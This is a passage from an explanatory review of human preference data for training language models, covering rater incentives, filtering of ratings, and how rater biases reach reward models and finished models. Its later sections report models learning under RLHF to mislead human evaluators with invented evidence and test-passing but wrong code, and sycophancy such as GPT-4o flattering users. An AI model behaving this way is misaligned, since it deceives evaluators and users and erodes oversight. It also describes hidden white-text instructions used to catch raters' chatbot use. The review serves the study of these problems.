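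Suppose a company mixes in 50 such questions, each with q at 95%, and pays a bonus for at least 40 expected answers. A rater who is careful on half the pairs has a 15% chance of earning the bonus. A rater who is careful on 80% of them has a 92% chance, and one who is careful on all of them is almost certain to earn it. The bonus therefore gives raters a good reason to be careful on more than half the pairs, but much less reason to go from 80% to 100%.

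Liu and colleagues show that this limits how much a company gains from adding gold questions. If effort were fixed, chance would quickly stop affecting who earned the bonus as the number of questions grew. But raters who are sure of passing can relax until they are close to the pass mark, where luck matters again. With n gold questions, the variance in whether a rater passes then falls only in proportion to

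1 / √(n log n)

so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

Liu and colleagues suggest finding gold questions cheaply by choosing the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. On the most certain tenth of pairs, one such model matched human labels more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried. However, the model learned from earlier raters, so new raters could lose a bonus for having different tastes. Liu and colleagues also suggest that experts could review the selected questions, which would help if the experts removed pairs that depend on taste.

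They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Some check questions were gold questions chosen in this way, and others contained an obvious instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who passed every check and people who failed at least one differed more in accuracy on ordinary questions when the checks were realistic gold questions.

This suggests that realistic questions are better at identifying accurate raters, but it does not show that a bonus made anyone more careful. Accuracy meant agreement with the dataset's labels, so raters who shared the tastes behind those labels would tend to do well on both the gold questions and the ordinary ones.

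### Learning to guess the expected answer

Raters who cannot tell which questions are gold have a reason to give the expected answer to all of them. That usually means finding the right answer when the question is factual, but guessing what the developer prefers when it involves a trade-off.

Suppose the pharmacist prefers B, the shorter answer about the two medicines, but suspects that the answer key favours A. Choosing A helps to earn the bonus if the pair is a gold question, and doesn't reduce the pharmacist's pay if it is an ordinary question, because nobody checks those. Even a 1% chance that the pair is gold is therefore a financial reason to choose A. Feedback on past gold questions would make the pharmacist better at guessing which answer the key favours.

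This follows from the incentives, but Liu and colleagues did not test it. Under descriptive guidelines, such guessing would distort the data and make raters appear to agree more than they do. A developer could reduce it by using gold questions only to check facts and attention, and by telling raters that they will never be penalised for a preference.

Raters may also learn to recognise the gold questions. If the set is small, they can compare the questions they were given and spot the ones that keep coming back. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

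### When raters use a chatbot

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published eight days after the story about Project Lily, reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox spoke to three contractors and saw internal documents, one of which indicated that the projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said people had been dismissed for using AI. One contractor admitted to using it and shared what they said was a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. No count exists of how many people have used AI in this way.

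Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to a passage from the article quoted in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

Reviewers check the contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast completion. Under the internal rules that Cox describes, reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the rules call unreliable, or any AI of their own, including Grammarly. They must judge the overall pattern and must not tell contractors what made them suspicious. Withholding the reasons makes cheating harder to hide, but also makes it harder for an honest person to answer a mistaken accusation.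 Where a vendor also penalises slow work, raters could get into trouble for working too fast or too slowly.

Most of these signs appear only in written comments. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and copies only the choice leaves little evidence beyond how long they took.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a Meta team hid text in its instructions to detect experts who pasted the whole task into a chatbot. The study had 25 experts compare AI-written research plans for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes per comparison. After catching someone using a language model in a pilot, the team added lines of white text that a person would not see on the white page but a chatbot would receive with the rest of the instructions. One line asked for the phrase "light-weight to create" in the written justification,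 which could expose an expert who copied the chatbot's reply.

Goel and colleagues also warned the experts that AI use would be easy to detect, and told the annotation service to enforce a strict ban. The trap works only when raters write a justification, and it would miss anyone who retyped the question, uploaded a screenshot or removed the odd phrase.

Using AI does not necessarily make a rater's labels worse. The Skywork raters produced better training data when they had search engines and AI assistants, but the researchers knew about this help and had set the rules for it. When a rater hides their use of AI, a developer paying for human judgement may unknowingly get an AI's instead.

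Some raters may not be trying to choose well. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor doubted this made much difference, which is probably right if only a few raters do it.

Copying from a chatbot could do more damage, because everyone who uses the same one may get the same answer. If 55% of raters would choose A on their own, but 30% of all raters copy a chatbot that always picks B, A's share falls to 38.5% and B gets the majority.

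The agreement rate might not reveal that some raters are copying a chatbot's answers. Suppose two raters who work independently agree 70% of the time, an independent rater and the chatbot agree 65% of the time, and two raters who copy the chatbot always agree. If 30% of raters copied, the overall agreement rate would be 71%, slightly higher than if none did.

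## What is lost when raters and disagreements are filtered out?

After raters finish, a developer can still change the preference data by combining several ratings into one label, discarding pairs on which raters disagreed, or deleting a rater's work altogether. Like selection before hiring, these steps can remove careless work, but also ratings from people who weigh things differently.

### Nvidia's filtering rule

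For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia collected three to five ratings of each pair of answers, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if any rater called both answers invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if those still differed by more than 2. If not, they rounded the average of the three.

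Suppose five raters compare the two answers about medicines and give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. Two of them prefer A, the answer with the caveat, and three prefer B. The closest three ratings are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2, so the label is "B is better". Nothing in the label shows that two raters preferred A. All five ratings average 0.4, which rounds to a tie.

A lone rater's strong view is also lost. If a pharmacist gives −3 because B fails to mention something dangerous, and three other raters give 1, the label is "B is slightly better". The label would be the same if the −3 came from someone who had misread the scale.

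Dropping pairs whose three closest ratings differ by more than 2 removes less disagreement than it seems to. It never removes a pair with five ratings, because at least three raters must favour the same answer, and three ratings on the same side of the scale cannot differ by more than 2. For example, Nvidia drops a pair rated 2, 2 and −2. If two more raters give it 2 and −2, the ratings are more evenly divided, but Nvidia keeps the pair, and the three ratings it retains are all 2.

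Once Nvidia has also left out the ties, all three ratings favour the same answer on every pair in the training data. Three ratings within 2 points of each other can favour different answers only if each is either 1 or −1, and the average of any such mixture rounds to 0, which counts as a tie.

### How filtering raises kappa

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) applied nearly the same rule to an earlier dataset and reported the weighted kappa at each stage. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculated the same measure for HelpSteer2 from the individual ratings, which it also released.

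| Ratings included | Kappa |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, all ratings, preference worked out from two separate scores | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, all ratings, direct comparison | 0.489 |
| The same, closest three ratings only, widely spread pairs dropped | 0.843 |
| The same, ties also dropped | 0.878 |

Filtering accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between 0.389 and 0.878. The rest probably comes from how the two teams measured preference. Nvidia asked raters directly which answer was better, while Zhang and colleagues subtracted one answer's helpfulness score from the other's. Zhang's team also included pairs that Nvidia had left out of HelpSteer2 because raters disagreed.

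To reach 0.878, Nvidia dropped 10% of the pairs and then 22% of those that remained, which left about 70%.

The same rule would make even random ratings look reliable. If three raters each picked one of the six options at random, kappa would be about 0. Keeping only the pairs with ratings within 2 points of each other would raise it to 0.83, and dropping ties would raise it to 0.86. The two steps together would remove 75% of the randomly rated pairs, so Nvidia's raters were clearly not guessing. But the final kappa is barely evidence of that, and the kappa before filtering and the share of pairs removed are much more informative.

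The effect of filtering is harder to tell for the original HelpSteer2 scores. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had three people score each answer and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during the project, then to 0.791 after a last round of filtering. The first increase reflects both clearer guidance on edge cases and several kinds of deletion. The team kept only the three closest scores, and the vendor removed work by raters who often disagreed with others or whom it considered "untrusted". Altogether, Nvidia and the vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

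The team allowed differences of up to 2 points partly because it knew that some of this disagreement came from legitimate personal preference rather than misunderstanding.

### Filtering can triple a reward gap

Filtering also makes a preference look stronger than it is. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B across many similar pairs, three raters judge each pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. All three choose B on 0.6³ = 21.6% of pairs and A on 0.4³ = 6.4%. B therefore wins 77% of the remaining pairs, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0.41 to 1.22.

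The gap triples because requiring three matching votes cubes the odds. In the ideal trained model, tripling every gap has the same effect as cutting the penalty weight to a third. A developer who meant only to clean the data would also make the model much less likely to give the answer that 40% of raters preferred.

### Why raters disagree

Whether this matters depends on what the raters disagreed about. Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Community Alignment) looked for pairs of answers on which raters had opposite preferences, leaving out pairs where the preferences were only slight. These disagreements made up 24% of HelpSteer2 and 39% of MultiPref, the dataset Jha used to compare experts with crowd workers. The researchers then read 50 of these pairs from each dataset and assigned one or more causes to each disagreement.

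| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt could mean different things | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
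| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements between raters involve individual preferences or unclear prompts. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and neither length is wrong.

This is good evidence that errors in the answers cause only a minority of disagreements, though with 50 pairs per dataset each percentage could be off by ten points or more. It is weaker evidence that the raters' preferences were carefully considered, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters. A rater who picks the longer answer without reading either one would produce the same disagreement about length as a rater who likes detail.

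### Reward models on split pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when people are divided between them. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on each dataset did not. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of being preferred when raters agreed and 80% when they were split.

The researchers then tested whether a small reward gap could identify a split pair. In a random draw of one split pair and one agreed pair, the split pair would have had the smaller gap between 44% and 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. For Nvidia's own 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, the figure was only 40% on MultiPref.

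Training on every individual rating made the models less confident overall but no better at telling pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Filtering therefore cannot be the only reason the models miss disagreement. A single score can't distinguish a mediocre answer from one that half of people love and half hate.

A reward model can learn to detect disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict a mean and a variance for each answer, so that a divisive answer gets a high variance. These models identified split pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted raters' choices as accurately as ordinary reward models. Another version, which predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. The gains are modest, and developers can get them only if they have kept the individual ratings.

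The same team recommends removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use AI raters. Among the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, 21 had one answer that complied and one that refused, and the benchmark's AI rater always preferred the one that complied. Removing such prompts stops a benchmark from penalising a model for a defensible policy. If they are also removed from training data, the model has to learn the policy from other examples.

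### Training on easy and hard pairs

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested what a reward model learns from pairs with different levels of agreement. They used only those pairs in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation data that more than one person had judged. From these they made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a set with a similar spread of agreement to the full data, and a random sample.

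The reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on new pairs, and the one trained on pairs with the lowest agreement was the least accurate. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's scores and experts' ratings of news summaries, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
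|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

People tend to agree when one summary is obviously worse. The model learned to recognise factual consistency from the highest-agreement pairs, but it learned much less from them about whether a summary was well organised or focused on the important points. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that developers could label the obvious pairs automatically and save people's time for the difficult ones.

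The lowest-agreement set did badly because some of its pairs had split votes, such as 11 to 11, so their labels were close to random. The result supports keeping moderately contested pairs, but a developer gains little by picking a winner when the vote is evenly split.

The differences between qualities are less certain. The random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the spread set, yet its reward model scored 0.69 on factual consistency while the spread set's scored 0.35. The researchers trained only one reward model per set, so chance may explain much of such gaps. They also used the four reward models to train a small summariser. The spread set again gave the best results and the lowest-agreement set the worst, but they measured this by word overlap with human-written summaries, a crude test of quality.

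### One reward for groups that want different things

Even if a developer keeps every rating, an ordinary reward model still gives each answer one score for everybody. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters' choices depend on information the model doesn't have, such as which group a rater belongs to, these scores rank answers by Borda count. This voting rule orders options by their average share of wins against all the others.

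Suppose the question about medicines has a third answer, C, which only tells the user to ask a pharmacist. Sixty percent of raters rank B first, then A, then C. The other 40% rank A first, then C, then B.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 60% | | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 40% | | 20% |

The reward model scores A highest, although most raters prefer B to A and most prefer B to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda count. The outcome isn't obviously bad, since nobody ranks A last. But it depends on including C in the comparison, because B would have won if raters had seen only A and B.

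Filtering can also change the winner. If three people judge each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, every comparison of A with C survives, but only 28% of those involving B do. B wins 77% of the surviving comparisons it appears in. A reward model fitted to the remaining data ranks B, the majority's favourite, above A, the compromise, even though the developer never decided to make that change.

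Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. If 80% of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, the reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out. Suppose reading about the grant makes each of them one point worse off and each of the other 20% ten points better off (invented figures). Mentioning it then benefits users by 1.2 points on average, even though they would vote four to one against it. A scale from −3 to 3 records some of this intensity, but Nvidia's rule tends to remove it when the people who care most are outnumbered.

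Random carelessness is less of a problem. The researchers also proved that if the hidden variation affects every answer in the same way, the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit, as it should. Careless mistakes roughly meet this condition if they don't favour any kind of answer, but differences in values don't meet it.

Their experiment used Anthropic's 2022 data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for a model trained on both. When the researchers instead predicted a range of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the low end, the figure fell from 25% to 13%,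 while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers. In practice, raters compare few of the endless answers a chatbot can write, so the result is a better guide to what reward models tend towards than to what a particular one will learn.

### Should developers remove inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings do not express a preference. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and their answers change from one occasion to the next. One rater in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, saw the same answer to "Hello" three times, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Including such a score as a minority view would make no sense.

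The team examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave the same answer scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 showed no real preference and that 14 showed a preference formed on the spot, depending on what the rater happened to notice. The team chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the shares can't be generalized to all ratings.

In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers split the raters at the median for inconsistency. Removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It also makes the data stricter, because the more consistent half scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on a 100-point scale.

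That does not show that the stricter verdicts are better. The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random groups of the same rater's scores, rather than by repeating questions. By this measure, a rater who distinguishes a dangerous privacy question from an innocent one looks less consistent than a rater who calls every privacy question harmful. The method could therefore remove some of the more discerning raters.

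Some verdicts would also flip no matter which raters the developer removed. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, keeping only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 verdicts, and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. The right comparison for both counts would be a randomly chosen half. The researchers say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

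OpenAI's 2020 summarisation team tested filtering the preference data for its reward models, and this generally made the models less accurate. Leaving out raters who agreed less with the researchers did not help. Labels that raters were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them still helped. However, the team had already dismissed its weakest raters, so this result doesn't show that developers should keep raters who click at random.

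The team had more success combining ratings. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually paid for only one label per comparison, because it preferred to have more comparisons.

Nvidia's results are the best argument for filtering. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 heavily filtered pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's much larger 2022 dataset and 66.1% on the first HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer. But HelpSteer2 also had better answers and more raters per answer, so filtering may explain only part of the gain. RewardBench designates one winner for every pair, so it cannot measure whether a model has lost a minority's preferences.

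### Telling carelessness from a minority view

Showing raters the same pairs twice can distinguish a careless rater from one with unusual priorities, which an agreement rate alone cannot do. Suppose two raters each match the majority on 70% of pairs. One shares the majority's views but marks the wrong answer 30% of the time. The other is careful and prefers the opposite answer on 30% of pairs. On a second pass, the careless rater repeats 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the original choices, and the careful one repeats nearly all of them.

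Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving each rater at least 15 to 20 repeated items, with 20 or more other items between an item and its repeat. Repeating 5% of the work adds about 5% to the cost. Fifteen to 20 repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary raters, since a consistency rate based on 20 items can easily be off by 20 percentage points.

Repeating pairs will not expose a rater who always chooses the longer answer, because that rater will make the same choice each time. A developer could catch this rater by including pairs in which the longer answer is plainly wrong. Swapping the order of the answers would expose a rater who always chooses the first.

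The kinds of pairs on which a rater disagrees with others can also help distinguish carelessness from different priorities. Careless mistakes should be scattered, while a rater with different priorities should disagree with the majority mostly on similar pairs, such as those where one answer has a caveat. Detecting this pattern takes many ratings from each person. HelpSteer2's raters judged about 75 pairs each on average, so even a rater's overall agreement rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten points.

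Nvidia already had another source of evidence, because its raters explained their preferences. In the example with five raters, someone could read the two outvoted raters' explanations before discarding their ratings. If both mention the missing caveat, they noticed a real omission. Nvidia might still overrule them under prescriptive guidelines that put brevity first, but it would have no reason to under descriptive guidelines.

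Some raters will have no preference, and they need a way to say so. Nvidia left out the tie option to discourage raters from staying neutral, then excluded 22% of the remaining pairs from training because the ratings averaged out to a tie. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" option and not penalising people for using it. A developer could then tell whether raters have no preference between two responses or disagree about which is better.

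## How much of this reaches the finished model?

Raters' choices are only one of the things that shape the answers users see. Buyl and colleagues found that language models copied raters' priorities much less closely than reward models did, so a habit that appears in the preference labels, or even in the reward scores, may not appear in the finished model's answers.

The rater preferences studied most are for longer answers, confident answers, and answers that agree with the user. To trace one of these preferences from raters to a finished model, researchers have to show that raters favour the trait, that a reward model learns to reward it, and that training on that reward increases the trait in the model's answers.

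### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tracked length through all three steps. They used three public sets of preferences. WebGPT, which covers answers to open questions, is the only one with labels from human raters. The set from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange relies on users' upvotes, and RLCD was made by prompting a language model for good and bad answers. They trained a reward model on each set, then used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. Lengths in the table are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

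| Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation between reward and length | Average length before and after training | Share of the reward gain that remains among answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 to 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange, upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 to 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, generated by a model | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 to 94 | 27% |

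The human raters preferred longer answers only slightly, yet the model trained on their choices more than doubled the length of its own. The Stack Exchange model's answers could lengthen less because they were already close to the length limit. The reward models also exaggerated the preference for length in the data. They learned little from most pairs, and the pairs they learned with confidence were mostly those in which the longer answer had won. Always picking the longer answer would have achieved about half of the WebGPT reward model's advantage over guessing, and a little less than half of the reward models' advantage on the other two sets.

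The researchers also tried rewarding length alone, up to a target. On WebGPT, language models imitating human judges preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. These judges may themselves be biased toward long answers.

To test whether the data were responsible, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, the link between reward and length disappeared. The trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before any preference training, and the judges preferred them 57% of the time to answers from the model trained on the unbalanced data. This is good evidence that the mix of preference data can change how much a finished model writes, although these preferences came from upvotes, not raters. On WebGPT, the balanced data produced a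 reward model that was right only 52.6% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model still favored longer answers almost as strongly after balancing.

For length, the evidence is weakest for the first link. Raters choose longer answers 55.7% of the time, but longer answers often contain more, so raters may like the content rather than the length. The second link still held in 2025, when the accuracy of Nvidia's reward models fell sharply on questions where the wrong answer was the longer one.

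### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions that told models to answer authoritatively or cautiously, among other styles. Crowd workers judged 1,500 of the answers. One group scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers checked a sample for errors themselves and found that crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Assertiveness ratings and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68.

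Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make answers shorter. The researchers excluded refusals when they compared errors, but differences in content could still explain some of the correlation with quality.

There is less evidence about how raters' preferences affect the finished model. Hosking and colleagues did not test a reward model, the step between the raters and the finished model. They did find that Meta's Llama 2 was more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same level of quality. But the two models differ in size and in much of their training, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of raters' preferences. The researchers call the result preliminary.

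The newer *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence differently, by how far a model's chosen answer to a multiple-choice question leads the runner-up. Across 13 versions of openly released models, all the training after pre-training multiplied this lead by between two and twenty, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few points. In the OLMo-2 and Tulu 3 families, the lead grew when developers fine-tuned the models on example answers and grew again during preference training, so ratings are at most part of the cause. The lead also measures how firmly a model chooses between options, whereas the crowd workers rewarded an authoritative tone.

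### Answers that persuade but are wrong

If raters miss errors in convincing answers, training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People judged the model's work from before and after reinforcement learning, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They practised first and earned more for correct verdicts.

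| Task | What supplied the reward in training | Rise in approval | Rise in share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | A reward model based on evaluators with no time limit | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Questions about a passage | A reward model based on visitors to Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

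Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The question-answering model learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote despite being partly wrong.

This is strong evidence that training can raise approval without raising quality. It also suggests that some practice and a bonus do not protect people who are short of time from being misled. But the evaluators had little ability to lose, since they were already wrong on more than 40% of the passage questions before the training, compared with 50% for guessing. The study also does not show that rushed labels are the cause, because none of the rewards came from time-limited raters, and the passage model became more misleading even when its reward came from people who could take as long as they liked.

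### Agreement with the user

The early evidence on sycophancy comes mostly from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, for example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

To see whether raters encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. Anthropic had largely let these raters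 follow their own intuitions, so the result may not apply to raters with detailed guidelines.

The researchers then tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user over an unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred an explained correction over the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers also favoured explained corrections, but less reliably on hard topics. These workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so they may have chosen the agreeing answer because it fooled them rather than because they like agreement.

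The link between the reward model and the finished model is the weakest here, because optimizing for the reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers were less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During its own reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 began to repeat users' mistakes more often and to tailor its feedback more to what they wanted to hear. It was already sycophantic when that stage began.

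Shapira and colleagues took many questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the top-scoring response from ever larger batches made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. A reward model that usually scores corrections higher can therefore still make sycophancy worse on a large minority of questions, and the overall effect depends on which questions a developer trains on.

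### The stage at which sycophancy appears

In 2026, two groups examined the published training stages of open models to see where sycophancy begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three small models for giving up a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image, for instance by validating feelings or avoiding direct advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

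| Test | Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tulu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
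| | Tulu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tulu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. The fine-tuned versions already scored at least 92% as high as the models did after preference training. The largest rise after fine-tuning, from 81.8% to 93.5% for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from reinforcement learning done after preference training.

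The 92% makes preference training look slightly less important than it was. A model with no tendency either way would score 50% on the opinion test. Tulu 3 scored 42 points above that after preference training, which supplied 7.2 of those points, or about a sixth.

These results also don't rule out human raters as a source of the sycophancy. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for Tulu 3, so its rows show the effect of an AI rater's labels. Much of the fine-tuning data came from stronger language models that had gone through preference training, and raters' tastes could have entered that way. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data also scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones on a measure based on the models' internal activity. Yang and colleagues have good evidence that most of the sycophancy in these models was there before preference training, but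 much weaker evidence about where it first came from.

Yao and colleagues argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. The first is giving weight to a claim in the prompt. Every pre-trained model they tested already did this, and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger described as usually wrong. The released models put pairs of such claims in the same order as the pre-trained models in 196 of 200 cases. The second behaviour is giving up an answer when the user merely objects. Pre-trained models rarely did this, at least on answers they held firmly, but every later version did it more often, and the behaviour was already present after fine-tuning.

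The two groups disagree about pre-trained models, which gave up correct answers most of the time in the first study and seldom did in the second, but their tests were quite different. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with citations, and had a language model judge free-form replies. Yao and colleagues made one bare objection and measured the probability of each option. Both found that preference training made Tulu 3 less likely to give in and OLMo models more likely to. If preference training can have either effect, the data and recipe matter more than the use of preferences as such.

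### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known case of a company blaming feedback for sycophancy, the feedback came from users rather than raters. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted in the OpenAI community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

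OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, and for this update it had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

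Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down get no guidelines, test or calibration, and they are judging replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement more when people judge replies to their own prompts, since someone with a false belief will tend to like an answer that shares it, while a rater reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to. Nobody has tested this properly, but Meta's Community Alignment dataset might allow a first check because its raters wrote some prompts and were given others.

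The episode also gives a little evidence in favour of trained judges. Before the release, a trial with a small number of users went well, but some of OpenAI's expert testers, who know its Model Spec closely, thought the model felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company followed the user results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

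OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal, or say what the primary signal consists of. If trained raters contributed to that signal, their labels may have been restraining sycophancy, but that is only an inference.

### Rival explanations

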